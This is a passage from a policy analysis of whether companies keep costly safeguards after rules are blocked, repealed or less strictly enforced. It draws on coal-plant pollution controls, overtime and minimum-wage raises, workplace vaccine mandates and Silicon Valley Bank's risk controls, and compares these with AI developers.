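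Doubt about the rules also had less effect on plant owners who could pass their costs on to customers. In parts of Texas, a state commission set electricity prices, and a company could charge customers a return on its investment in a scrubber. Other Texas plants sold power on a competitive market, where no return was guaranteed. Doubt reduced emission cuts about three times as much at the competitive plants as at the regulated ones. AI developers resemble the competitive plants in this respect, because no commission guarantees them a return on what they spend on safeguards.

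Waiting to install a scrubber was expensive for plants that eventually had to comply, because they kept buying permits they would not otherwise have needed. Plants in Minnesota benefited financially from waiting. *Waiting for the Courts* estimates that compliance costs rose by $124 million overall. Two 2017 drafts by Dorsey gave figures of $386 million and $252 million, so the estimate evidently depends heavily on the method.

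### What owners thought the mercury rule's chances were

Dorsey could identify the plants that faced more doubt, but not how likely their owners thought the rule was to be enforced. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2022) tries to estimate this probability, ρ, for a different rule, the Mercury and Air Toxics Standards. The EPA completed the rule in 2012 and required coal- and oil-fired plants to comply by 2015, though many got an extra year. Several states challenged the rule, and in 2015 the Supreme Court told the EPA to justify it better but left it in force.

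The three economists inferred what owners believed from their decisions about 310 coal generators that sold power on competitive markets. Of these, 93 were in states with their own mercury standards, which had attracted few serious legal challenges, so they show how owners behave when they are sure that a rule is coming. The other 217 faced only the federal rule. The economists calculated that, for their decisions to make sense, the owners of these generators must have put the chance of enforcement at 100% in 2012, 43% in 2014 and almost 100% in 2015.

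The raw counts give some idea of where these estimates come from.

| Years before the deadline | State rule: installed controls | State rule: closed | Federal rule: installed controls | Federal rule: closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 30 | 5 | 14 | 69 |

Under the state rules, owners installed 26 of the 30 sets of controls before the final year. Under the federal rule, they left nine of the 14 until the final year, when it was clearer that the rule would survive. Dorsey found the same delay.

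The table also shows why the 43% should be treated with caution. Most generators that responded to the federal rule closed instead of installing pollution controls. Natural gas had become much cheaper by then, which made coal less profitable, and the federal rule was stricter than some of the state rules. The economists estimate that complying with the federal rule cost $883 million per generator, compared with $312 million for a state rule. They adjust for these differences, but if the adjustment is too large or too small, the estimated probabilities will be wrong. The fall and recovery in confidence is more credible than the exact figure for any year.

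Their other main result is that doubt about a rule does not always increase pollution. In their example, a generator expects to earn $150 million and might have to spend $200 million on controls. If its owner has to decide whether to close before the court rules, and thinks the rule has a 50% chance of being upheld, the expected cost of controls is $100 million and the generator stays open. If the court rules first, the generator closes half the time. Doubt has the opposite effect on a generator that expects to earn only $50 million. It closes if its owner has to decide before the ruling, but would stay open half the time if the court ruled first.

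Many coal generators were close to closing. Gowrisankaran and colleagues estimate that deciding in 2012 whether the mercury rule would stand would have raised expected profits by $1.39 billion but also increased the cost of pollution by between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion, partly because fewer generators would have closed. They add in a later summary of the study that an early decision would have reduced pollution if closure had been unlikely. The leading AI developers do not seem close to leaving the business, so doubt about a rule is more likely to make them omit a safeguard than shut down.

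### When a government has reversed itself before

Owners may also judge a rule by what the same government did with earlier ones. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) examined states that required some of their electricity to come from renewable sources. Companies invested less in new renewable plants in states that had previously passed and then repealed a law restructuring the electricity industry. The repealed law was not about renewable energy, so investors seem to have come to doubt the state's laws more generally. Similarly, an AI developer that saw Biden's reporting requirement lose its basis on Trump's first day in office might put less trust in the next federal rule.

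Fabrizio's evidence is less direct than Dorsey's, because a past repeal is only a rough indicator of how secure investors felt. States that abandoned restructuring may also have differed in other ways that mattered to wind farm developers, such as who could sell power to whom.

*Pollution Abatement Investment under Financial Frictions and Policy Uncertainty* (2023) reports that companies short of finance were less likely than others to invest in pollution controls, and that the gap was wider when future regulation was uncertain, for instance around close elections for governor. This is an association, and companies that struggle to borrow may also be worse run. But it suggests that uncertainty about a law could affect well-funded and struggling AI developers differently.

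*The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty* (Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues, 2026), an economy-wide study, used newspaper coverage to measure uncertainty. It found that when uncertainty rose, investment and research spending fell more at companies with more at stake in climate policy. Emissions also fell, but so did economic output, so the lower emissions do not show that companies installed more controls.

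Wang found that companies adopted technology to reduce pollution when climate policy was more uncertain, which is closer to the opposite of Dorsey's result. The results may differ because Dorsey's plants faced a rule that might disappear, whereas climate policy can also be uncertain because a stricter rule may be coming. Wang also found that polluting companies were more likely to face EPA enforcement and penalties in uncertain periods. If ρ was higher in those periods, Dorsey's model would predict more spending on controls. We can't learn much about rollbacks from a study that measures only how unsure companies are, and not which way they expect the law to move.

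### After the money is spent

By April 2016, nearly all coal- and oil-fired plants had installed the controls the mercury rule required. Two years later, while the Trump administration was reconsidering the rule's legal basis, the Clean Energy Group (2018), the Edison Electric Institute and five other utility groups and unions asked the EPA to leave the rule in place. They wrote that owners had spent more than $18 billion on compliance and that the controls were installed and operating. E&E News' *In about-face, utilities urge EPA to keep mercury rule* describes the request as a reversal by an industry that had opposed the rule.

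The utilities may have supported the rule mainly to recover their costs. State commissions were still deciding how much of the $18 billion companies could charge to their customers, and it is easier to justify a bill for equipment that the law requires. In a second letter, the Clean Energy Group (2019) and nine other organizations, including an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, warned that rescinding the rule could jeopardize the recovery of these costs. The large power companies American Electric Power and Duke Energy also wanted the rule kept because they couldn't recoup the money, according to Bloomberg Law's *We Already Spent the Money, Keep Air Toxics Rule* (2018).

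Companies that had not paid for the controls felt differently. Bloomberg Law's *Murray Energy, Power Industry Divided Over Keeping EPA Mercury Rule* (2018) reports that Murray Energy, the country's largest underground coal mining company, wanted the administration to rescind the rule completely. The company had no scrubbers to pay off, and analysts thought the rule was reducing demand for coal.

The utilities continued to support the rule. After the Biden administration restored its legal basis, the institute thanked the EPA in *EEI Commends EPA for Restoring the Appropriate and Necessary Determination for MATS* (2023).

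These letters are good evidence that one-off costs can lead a rule's opponents to defend it, at least when the rule helps them recover the money. They are weaker evidence that the companies would have kept running the controls without the rule. The same groups asked the EPA to consider requiring fewer performance tests at units that ran less often, so they were still trying to reduce their ongoing costs.

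A later version of the rule fits this pattern. In 2024, the Biden administration tightened the limit on fine particles that carry toxic metals, required plants to monitor them continuously, and ended a more lenient mercury limit for plants that burn lignite, a low-grade coal. *Final Rule Rescinding 2024 MATS Rule and Reinstating 2012 Standards* (Hart-Curran, 2026) describes how the second Trump administration first exempted most of the regulated plants from the new requirements until July 2029, and then repealed them in February 2026. The repeal removed requirements that would have meant new spending and kept the 2012 limits, which plants had already paid to meet. EPA put the savings in compliance costs at $670 million in its fact sheet on the repeal, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026).

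Opponents of the repeal pointed to the EPA's finding that 93% of the industry already met the 2024 particle limit. The agency agreed that plants were mostly doing better than the 2012 rule required, but did not think this made the cost of a stricter rule reasonable. It also cited the widespread compliance as a sign that the older methods of checking emissions worked well enough. Maxwell and colleagues' model treats voluntary overperformance as a way to avoid new rules, but overperformance can also help a government justify removing an existing one.

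The repeal matters most for plants that had not yet met the stricter standard. The EPA expects mercury emissions in 2030 to be 23%, or about 1,400 pounds, higher than if the 2024 rule had stayed in place. This forecast mainly reflects cuts that plants would otherwise have had to make, and it does not show that any owner will remove a working control.

### Controls that cost money to run

An owner can leave a pollution control in place and stop using it. The main device for removing nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, needs a steady supply of ammonia or a similar chemical, so switching it off saves money. Under an emissions trading program, running the device makes financial sense only if removing a ton costs less than a permit to emit one. When permits became cheap, some owners stopped running devices they had already paid for.

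In a 2016 rule on smog that crosses state lines, the EPA estimated that turning these idle devices back on would cost about $1,400 per ton, and it tightened state limits on the assumption that owners would do so. That year, Maryland petitioned the agency about 36 generating units in five upwind states, complaining that the owners had installed nitrogen-oxide controls but were not running them fully in summer, when smog is worst.

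In this case, some owners stopped running the controls because the financial reason to run them had weakened, even though no government had repealed a rule. This supports the distinction between one-off and running costs.

It is harder to say whether something similar happened after the mercury exemptions. *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump's Free Pass to Pollute*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, reports that sulfur dioxide from power plants rose by 18.3% between 2024 and 2025, while coal plants generated only 11% more electricity. If nearly all the sulfur dioxide came from coal, the plants emitted about 7% more for each unit of electricity. The group concluded that owners had neglected their controls or turned them off. FOX 35 Orlando's *Pollution from power plants spiked last year, report finds* gives a more useful comparison from the same analysis. Emissions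 rose by 24% at the 71 coal plants that had sought and received exemptions, and by 12.6% at the others.

That difference could arise if owners cut running costs when they felt safe from penalties, but it could also arise if the exempted plants increased their output more or burned coal with more sulfur. Owners also chose whether to ask for an exemption, and those with the dirtiest plants had the most reason to. NRDC is suing to block the exemptions, so it has an interest in the cost-cutting explanation.

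The exemptions also gave owners only limited freedom. NRDC's *Trump Proclamation Exempts Nation's Dirtiest Coal Plants from Mercury & Air Toxics* explains that plants still had to meet the 2012 rule, so they could not turn off their controls outright. In NRDC's *The Pollution That Causes Acid Rain Is Back on the Rise*, Amanda Levin, the group's director of policy analysis, says that more than 90% of the exempted facilities already had the equipment to meet the 2024 limits. The exemption could therefore save most of them little except running costs.

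The explanations are hard to separate at the Roxboro plant in North Carolina. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) attributes a jump in the plant's mercury emissions to heavier use. Between January 2023 and November 2025, however, its generation rose by about 50% while its mercury emissions rose by 193%, so it also emitted more mercury per unit of electricity. The cause could be neglected controls, different coal, or equipment that works badly when a plant keeps changing its output.

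The EPA's relaxation of enforcement in March 2020 has a clearer starting date. The agency announced that it did not expect to seek penalties for missed routine monitoring and reporting if COVID-19 was the cause. Limits on pollution stayed in place, but a company that exceeded them had less reason to fear getting caught. *The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021) compared counties that had many industrial sites reporting toxic releases with counties that had few. After the announcement, air pollution in the counties with many sites rose by more than a tenth relative to the others.

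Companies had little warning, so the study tests how they responded to non-enforcement itself rather than to the expectation of it. The relaxation ended at the end of August, too soon for removing equipment to be worthwhile, so any response must have come mostly from how companies ran their plants. But the economists measured air pollution by county, not emissions from each smokestack. Lockdowns also changed traffic and factory output at the same time, perhaps differently in industrial counties. The study makes it plausible that companies took less care when the EPA stopped checking, but it doesn't show which safeguards they neglected.

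Records of how much ammonia or limestone each plant used would show whether its owner was running the controls. Ideally, economists could compare similar plants with and without an exemption, at the same output and burning the same coal. They would also need a case in which a government fully repealed a rule after companies had complied, and no state law or older federal rule limited the same emissions. The mercury rule is not such a case, because no administration has withdrawn the 2012 limits.

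### Rushing to act before a rule applies

A company that expects stricter rules may prepare for them, but it may also rush to do what they will forbid. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied this among forest owners in North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker, then endangered, nests in old pines, and federal law restricts logging where it lives. An owner can avoid the restrictions by cutting the pines before the birds move in.

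Using data on more than 1,000 forest plots from 1984 to 1990, Lueck and Michael found that owners were more likely to cut a plot if it was close to known woodpeckers, and that they cut the trees at a younger age. The age matters because woodpeckers live near old pines, which owners might have been about to sell anyway. Ordinary logging could explain why owners cut more near the birds, but not why they cut younger trees. The study can't rule out other local differences, such as a nearby sawmill that paid well for small trees. Still, it is fairly strong evidence that a law can lead owners of land it does not yet cover to cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

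Power plants that were fairly sure the Clean Air Interstate Rule would apply to them cut emissions years before the deadline, because the EPA let them save the spare permits. The forest owners had the opposite incentive, since they got nothing for keeping old trees and risked losing the right to sell them. The effect of an expected tightening therefore depends partly on whether the rule rewards or penalizes early restraint. An AI licensing law that covered only new models would give developers a reason to release models before it took effect. The harm might be easier to limit than in a forest, since a later rule could still apply to a model that a company runs on its own servers.

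## Pay and workplace protections after a rule is blocked or repealed

In two American cases that economists have studied, employers mostly kept raises they had given to satisfy a rule after the rule was gone. They had a financial reason to undo them, since a raise costs money for as long as it is paid and leaves no equipment behind. Some power plant owners switched off pollution controls that cost money to run once the financial reason for running them had weakened. At least one large company's COVID-19 vaccination rule also lasted about two weeks. The raises may have lasted longer partly because workers had come to expect the pay and would have resented losing it.

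### Raises for a rule that never took effect

US law requires employers to pay most workers one and a half times their normal rate for each hour beyond 40 a week. Salaried staff with managerial or professional duties are exempt if their pay meets a threshold that the Labor Department sets. In May 2016, the department announced that it would raise this threshold from $455 to $913 a week, or $47,476 a year, on 1 December. The change would have given overtime protection to another 20% of salaried workers.

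Suppose an assistant manager earns $880 a week and works 45 hours. Employers typically divide a salary by 40 to get the hourly rate, here $22, so five hours of overtime at time and a half would cost $165 a week. Raising the salary to $913 would cost $33 a week and make the manager exempt again. For someone earning $500, the raise would cost $413 a week and the overtime about $94, so the employer would do better to pay the overtime or cut the hours.

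On 22 November, nine days before the deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the rule. Few employers had expected this. *The Labor Market Effects of Expanding Overtime Coverage* (Quach, 2021) found no report on the lawsuit in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times* between its filing in September and the ruling. Many companies had already raised salaries or promised to. The Trump administration stopped defending the $913 threshold in June 2017, and by then employers had little reason to think it would return.

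Quach used records from ADP, a company that processes paychecks for about one in six American workers. The records list each person's base salary separately from overtime and bonuses, which surveys rarely do. Quach sorted salaried workers into narrow bands of weekly pay, counted the workers in each band in April and December 2016, and compared the change with the change between the same months in earlier years. If the rule caused raises, the number of workers should fall in the bands below $913 and rise in those just above it, and only in 2016.

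The average company's number of salaried workers paid between the old and new thresholds fell from 8.4 to 6.8, and a spike in the number of salaried workers appeared at the new threshold of $913 a week, which was absent in the four previous years. Of every 100 workers in the affected range, about five got a raise to the new threshold and about 11 moved from a salary to hourly pay. Most of the others saw neither change. Those who got raises would otherwise have earned up to $180 a week less than the threshold, and their median raise was 5.8%, or roughly $50 a week.

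### Why employers did not take the money back

An employer who regrets a raise can recover the money without cutting anyone's salary. It can give the worker smaller raises in later years, until pay is back where it would have been, or it can hire the next person at the old rate. Quach (2025), in *Wage Hysteresis and Entitlement Effects*, followed pay for 18 months after the judge's ruling and found that employers did neither. Workers whose pay the rule had affected got raises as fast as those who had already earned more than $913, and new employees did not start at lower pay. Companies with many affected workers had higher wage bills than companies with none, but employed about as many people. (The 2021 draft had reported some job losses.)

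The spike at $913 shrank slowly from early 2017. Normal annual raises could explain this, since they move workers above $913, so the decline isn't clear evidence that employers changed their minds.

Employers seem to have treated the higher salary as the starting point for later raises. The usual account of why wages rarely fall, that workers resent a cut in the number on their paycheck, doesn't easily explain this, because employers could have avoided a visible cut by freezing salaries while inflation lowered their real value. Survey responses collected by the Labor Department suggest that employers were worried about morale, as workers had apparently come to feel entitled to the higher salary.

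Entitlement is a weaker explanation for new employees' pay, because they had no old salary to lose. But a new manager who earned $50 a week less than a colleague would have an obvious reason to complain. Employers may also have found the raises worth paying because workers at the threshold became less likely to leave, and replacing a manager is expensive. The survey answers support the morale explanation, but a company might rather tell the government that it cares about morale than admit that it had been underpaying people. The two explanations overlap, since unhappy managers are more likely to quit.

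In the earlier inequality, S is the saving from taking back a raise, and V includes the loss from upsetting staff. Taking back a $50 weekly raise saves $2,600 a year. Suppose it also makes the worker 30 percentage points more likely to leave, and finding and training a replacement costs $10,000. The employer then expects to lose $3,000, which is more than it saves, so it keeps the raise even if it is certain the rule will never return. The 30-point and $10,000 figures are invented, but they show why an employer might keep paying a modest ongoing cost that the law no longer requires.

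Some forecasters had expected employers to lower base pay to cover the cost of overtime protection. Heritage Foundation's *Salaried Overtime Requirements* cited research in which employers offset most or all of the cost this way. Quach found no sign that employers cut base pay in 2016. Quach (2026), a later paper with the same title as the 2021 draft, reached the same conclusion about 19 state threshold increases, which did take effect.

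### Promises were easier to withdraw than raises

Walmart and Kroger had already raised their managers' salaries above the threshold, and they kept the raises after the ruling. Employers that had not yet paid anything had more freedom to change their plans. The University of Maryland and Arizona State University withdrew promises to raise salaries or pay overtime, and Burger King put off a plan to move salaried managers to hourly pay.

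Surveys from the following weeks also show some retreat. *Injunction Be Damned! Businesses Forge Ahead With Overtime Changes* (Quittner, 2016) describes a poll of small businesses in which 84% said they still planned to make their overtime changes. In a survey by the consultancy Korn Ferry Hay Group, reported in OnLabor's *The New Rule*, only 56% of employers still planned to comply, and of those that had been planning raises for exempt staff, 65% said they would go ahead. Both surveys recorded intentions, so they are less reliable than the payroll data, but they suggest that a sizable minority of planned raises were in doubt.

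The episode is limited evidence about rollbacks in general for two reasons. First, employers mostly chose to give raises that cost them little. Quach's study therefore shows that inexpensive raises survived, but it can't show what would have happened to a $400 raise, because hardly any employer gave one. Second, employers expected the rule to take effect. If they had expected the judge to block it, many would presumably have waited, as the owners of coal plants in Florida, Minnesota and Texas did.

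The Labor Department later planned to raise the threshold to $1,128 a week in January 2025, but federal courts blocked that increase too, so the threshold was still $684 in June 2026. Payroll records could test whether employers learned from 2016. If they did, the records should show fewer early raises the second time. Fabrizio's finding that companies invested less in states that had previously repealed a law is consistent with that prediction.

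### A minimum wage that rose and fell

Employers in Johnson County, Iowa, had to follow their rule for longer. The county raised its minimum wage from the federal level of $7.25 an hour to $8.20 in November 2015, $9.15 in May 2016 and $10.10 in January 2017, a total increase of 39%. Iowa's legislature then barred counties from setting their own minimum wages. The bill became law in less than two months, and the county's minimum returned to $7.25 on 1 April 2017.

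Huet-Vaughn and Piqueras (2023), in *The Asymmetric Effect of Wage Floors*, studied how pay changed in the county's restaurants, which employ many people at or near the minimum wage. Because no other county is quite like Johnson County, they combined several where the minimum had stayed at $7.25, weighting them so that their combined record of restaurant pay and employment before November 2015 matched Johnson County's. If the match is good, the combination shows roughly what would have happened in Johnson County without the increase.

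Restaurant pay rose by about 7% relative to the comparison counties in the year after the first increase, and it did not fall after the repeal. From the first increase to the end of 2022, more than five years after the repeal, pay was 7.5% higher than in the comparison counties. Huet-Vaughn and Piqueras repeated the analysis for counties where nothing had changed and found that chance alone produced a gap as striking as Johnson County's about one time in 20 (p = 0.053).

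Inflation makes this result more surprising. Consumer prices rose by 9.1% in the year to June 2022, so a restaurant that wanted to return to its old pay level in real terms could have got most of the way there in a year by not raising wages. The gap with other counties persisted anyway. Advertised pay for new restaurant jobs also seems to have stayed higher after the repeal, though only about 4% of the advertisements stated a wage and the difference was not statistically significant.

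Restaurants may have kept paying more because the law had forced them to try higher pay and they found it was good for business, for example because fewer people quit. Or their workers may have come to see $10 an hour as fair and refused to work for less. Huet-Vaughn and Piqueras tried to separate these explanations by looking at companies that advertised restaurant jobs both inside and outside the county. A company that had learned in Johnson County that higher pay was profitable should have raised pay at its other restaurants. Compared with companies that had never operated in the county, these companies changed the wages they advertised elsewhere by less than half of one percent.

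That favors the explanation based on workers' expectations. It also fits a laboratory experiment by Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006), in which a temporary minimum wage raised the lowest pay that participants would accept, even after the minimum was removed. But the test in Iowa is not very precise. It can rule out that companies raised advertised pay elsewhere by more than about 5.5%, but they may have learned a lesson that led to a smaller increase.

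The data record average weekly pay, which would also rise if restaurants gave people longer hours or cut their lowest-paid jobs. Restaurant employment in the county fell gradually from 2019 and averaged 14% below the comparison over the whole period, though this could be chance. The decline began almost two years after the repeal, so it can't explain why pay held up at first, but it might explain some of the gap in later years. County officials also kept urging employers to pay $10.10 and published a schedule of suggested increases. In the laboratory experiment, a recommended wage had an effect similar to that of a compulsory one. Some of what looks like a lasting effect of the repealed law may therefore be an effect of the county's continued recommendations.

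### Vaccine rules that some employers dropped at once

In November 2021, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued an emergency rule that would have required workers at companies with at least 100 employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 or to wear a mask and take a weekly test. The rule covered about 84 million workers. The Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three on 13 January 2022, in *NFIB v. OSHA*.

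At the start of January, Starbucks told its roughly 228,000 US employees that they would have to be vaccinated by 9 February or take weekly tests. It dropped the plan less than a week after the ruling. Its chief operating officer, John Culver, told staff that the company respected the decision and would comply, although the court had only removed a legal duty on employers and Starbucks could still require vaccination. The company continued to encourage staff to get vaccinated. General Electric also suspended its vaccine-or-test policy after the ruling.

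Other employers kept their vaccine mandates. Citigroup announced in October 2021 that its US staff must be vaccinated, citing a separate federal order covering government contractors and the safety of employees returning to the office. A court blocked the contractor order in December, but Citigroup still enforced its January deadline, by which time about 99% of the staff had complied. Carhartt, which makes work clothes, told employees the day after the Supreme Court's ruling that it would keep its mandate because an unvaccinated workforce was a risk to both people and the business. The decision led to calls for a boycott.

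United Airlines had required vaccination since August 2021, before the government announced either rule. United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, defended the policy in a memo to staff two days before the Supreme Court ruled. He wrote that more than one United employee a week had been dying of COVID-19 before the requirement, and that no vaccinated employee had died of it in the previous eight weeks.

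The companies that kept their mandates either had adopted them before OSHA's rule or gave reasons that did not depend on it. Starbucks, which dropped its plan, had adopted it to meet the rule. A November 2021 survey of 543 employers by the consultancy Willis Towers Watson suggests that many were in Starbucks's position. About 18% already required vaccination and 7% planned to require it regardless of what happened in court, but 32% planned to require it only if OSHA's rule took effect. The date a company adopted a safeguard may therefore be a useful clue to its motive, and an observer can check the date more easily.

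The two companies also faced different costs. Testing thousands of unvaccinated people every week is a continuing expense, while vaccination is largely done once someone has had the shots. Citigroup had already been through most of the disruption, with 99% of its staff compliant, so abandoning the mandate would have saved it little. Starbucks still had the testing ahead of it, while restaurants were struggling to find staff.

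The Starbucks case doesn't contrast cleanly with the overtime rule, because the vaccine plan had not yet taken effect. Dropping it was more like the University of Maryland's withdrawal of a promised raise than like a pay cut. Employees also disagreed about whether they wanted the plan. Nearly everyone who gets a raise would object to losing it, but some Starbucks workers must have been relieved when the company dropped the mandate. This disagreement reduces V for an employer, and could make it negative if enough people were ready to quit over the mandate. The evidence also comes from companies well known enough to make the news, and no payroll records show what thousands of less prominent employers did.

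### What inspections and publicity add

If a government stops enforcing a safety rule, the effect depends on whether inspections change what employers do. Companies with poor records attract more inspections, so simply comparing inspected companies with uninspected ones could make inspections look useless or even harmful.

California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4% drop in injury rates and a 26% drop in the cost of injuries. The researchers found no evidence that the inspections reduced employment or sales, or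 put companies out of business.

Both groups were subject to the same rules, so this is strong evidence that enforcement itself has an effect. But the evidence is about what happens when an inspector arrives, and safety need not fall by the same amount when inspectors stop coming. A factory that has fitted guards to its machines will probably keep them, for the same reason that power plants keep their scrubbers. It might more easily give up regular safety training.

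Publicizing an inspection can improve safety at workplaces that no inspector has visited. In 2009, OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with large fines, generally above a cutoff of about $40,000. Chance largely determines whether a fine falls just above or just below such a cutoff, so Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared nearby workplaces in the two cases. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73% fewer violations and fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

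An agency could therefore lose much of its influence by no longer issuing press releases, even if it kept the same rules and number of inspectors. Gaining influence through publicity is harder in AI, because a press release needs a finding to report, and no federal agency has had the power to inspect a developer's offices and cite it for a violation. The external auditors that frontier developers had until the end of 2026 to hire could supply such findings, but the public would learn of them only if someone published them.

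### Whether anyone would miss an AI safeguard

A worker who takes a pay cut knows the old salary and the new one, bears the whole loss, and can look for another job. Few people outside an AI developer would see the loss of a safeguard that clearly. If the developer loosens a misuse filter, customers may notice only that the model refuses fewer requests, and like it better. In this respect an AI safeguard is more like the Starbucks plan than a salary, because some of the people affected are glad to lose it.

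Expectations therefore probably protect most AI safeguards much less than they protect pay. This is an argument from analogy, but researchers could test it by listing the dates on which developers weakened safeguards and checking whether cancellations, complaints and press coverage rose afterward. They could also check whether these rose more for safeguards that customers could see. The list would need to include cases that came to light only later, through an audit or a former employee, because press coverage would reveal only the changes that people noticed.

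A developer could learn more from an experiment with a safeguard whose removal would endanger no one, such as a reminder to check the model's answers. It would remove the safeguard for one random group of customers without telling them, remove it for a second group and tell them, and leave a third group's service unchanged. If customers in the first group left or complained more than those in the third, they noticed the loss without being told, as workers notice a pay cut. If only the second group reacted, keeping the safeguard would depend on someone announcing its removal.

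The experiment should also include both new customers and people who had used the service for years. If long-standing customers objected more to the same change, that would be evidence that people become more likely to defend a safeguard as they get used to it. But a reminder is a trivial safeguard, and customers might care more about a serious one, or might never learn that it had existed.

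## Bank and broker safeguards after rules or supervision are loosened

A bank's customers can see its overdraft fees but not how well it has protected itself against a rise in interest rates. If the other-pressures view is right, a bank would be quicker to weaken that protection than to raise its fees once regulators relax. The harm could also take years to appear, since a bank with poor risk controls can stay profitable until conditions change.

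Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank that served technology startups, failed in March 2023. The case is unusually well documented because SVB's main federal supervisor, the US central bank, known as the Federal Reserve or Fed, released many of its normally confidential records on the bank along with a review in April 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that the reviewers wrote with hindsight and in less than seven weeks.

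### A higher threshold and lighter supervision

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress told the Fed to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. In May 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, though it let the Fed apply the standards to groups with at least $100 billion. The Fed then raised its own cutoff for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, and in 2019 it set lighter requirements for banks just above that cutoff.

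The old rules would soon have applied to SVB. It would have had to submit a plan by April 2019 for its capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. In 2020, the Federal Reserve would have given it its first stress test, which estimates how a bank would fare in a severe downturn. Under the new rules, that test was not due until 2024. The Fed found that moving the cutoff delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

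Supervision also changed in ways that no law required, a mild form of rollback by non-enforcement that outsiders had almost no way of noticing. Fed staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticizing them, although no written policy required this. In 2021, staff warned SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers wouldn't pursue it. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*, the hours scheduled for supervising SVB fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic.

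### How SVB's controls weakened

SVB grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, as investors put more money into startups and the startups deposited it at the bank. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money if they began to doubt the bank. SVB put much of the money into government-backed mortgage bonds maturing in ten years or more. These were very unlikely to default, but a bond that pays a fixed 2% loses value when new bonds pay 4%.

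Figures in the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* allow a rough estimate of SVB's exposure to rising interest rates. At the end of 2022, SVB had about $91 billion in bonds that it intended to keep until they matured. Their average duration was 6.2 years, so their market value fell by roughly 6.2%, or $5.6 billion, for each percentage point that rates rose. SVB's core capital was $13.7 billion, so a rise of about two and a half points would have caused losses on these bonds as large as its capital. Accounting rules let SVB value the bonds at what it had paid for them, so the losses did not reduce the capital it reported.

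The bank had safeguards against this danger, including internal limits on interest-rate risk and hedges, which are contracts that gain value when rates rise. It had exceeded its long-term limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022, it responded by changing its assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which reduced the calculated risk without changing the actual risk. It also removed hedges while rates were rising. From July 2022, it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it had enough ready money for a crisis, and it switched to less conservative assumptions for those tests too.

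SVB was short of people responsible for these controls. ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) reports that the chief risk officer stepped down in April 2022 and that the bank apparently had no full-time replacement for most of the rest of the year. SVB revealed this in a filing a week before it failed. McMurray's *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* quotes a supervisor who thought SVB might have had just one person on its oversight staff checking the risks from outside suppliers.

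The rollback probably doesn't explain all of this, because the rules for SVB were getting stricter by 2022, when it removed its hedges. It had moved into closer supervision in February 2021 after passing $100 billion in assets, and supervisors spent far more time on it in 2022. A bank worried mainly about its regulator would probably have kept its hedges that year. According to the Fed, managers removed them to protect short-term profits, which determined their pay.

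The rollback better explains the safeguards that SVB never built. It let the bank grow rapidly for about three more years before supervisors expected it to have a large bank's controls. One SVB director told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth. SVB resembled the power plants that put off buying scrubbers, though it had no pending court ruling to wait for.

### Who could see the problem

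Supervisors had issued 54 formal findings about problems at SVB since 2019, and 31 were still open when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. But according to a speech described in EconoTimes' *BIS publishes speech on failures in Silicon Valley Bank oversight* (2026), they never ordered it to change the bond holdings that contributed to its collapse. They rated the bank's access to ready money "strong" through 2021 and did not lower any of its ratings until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required SVB to fix its problems, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

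Most investors were less worried. On 1 March 2023, only one of 24 stock analysts advised selling SVB's shares, and its credit ratings had been stable since 2015. Banks have to disclose losses on their bonds in their financial statements, but investors had to read SVB's closely to work out what the figures meant. Some traders had been betting against the bank since April 2022.

On 8 March, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, but California's regulator closed it that day. The failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

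The bank failed almost five years after the 2018 law, but only about a year after interest rates began to rise. An economist studying the law's effects in 2021 would have found a fast-growing bank with satisfactory ratings, and might have concluded that lighter rules did no harm.

### Would the old rules have prevented the failure?

The Federal Reserve assessed whether SVB would have met the rules in force before 2019. The most important of these was the liquidity coverage ratio, which divides a bank's cash and easily sold assets by the money it would expect to flow out in a bad month. Banks under the full rule must keep the ratio at 100% or higher.

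| Requirement under the old rules | What SVB's figures show |
|---|---|
| Full liquidity coverage ratio of 100% | 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023 |
| Enough stable funding for a year | Met |
| Capital ratio that counts losses on bonds available for sale | 10.4%, instead of the 12.1% it reported |
| Stress test by the Fed | First test in 2020, instead of 2024 |

To comply in February 2023, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets. It would also have had to publish its ratio every quarter, which might have alerted investors earlier.

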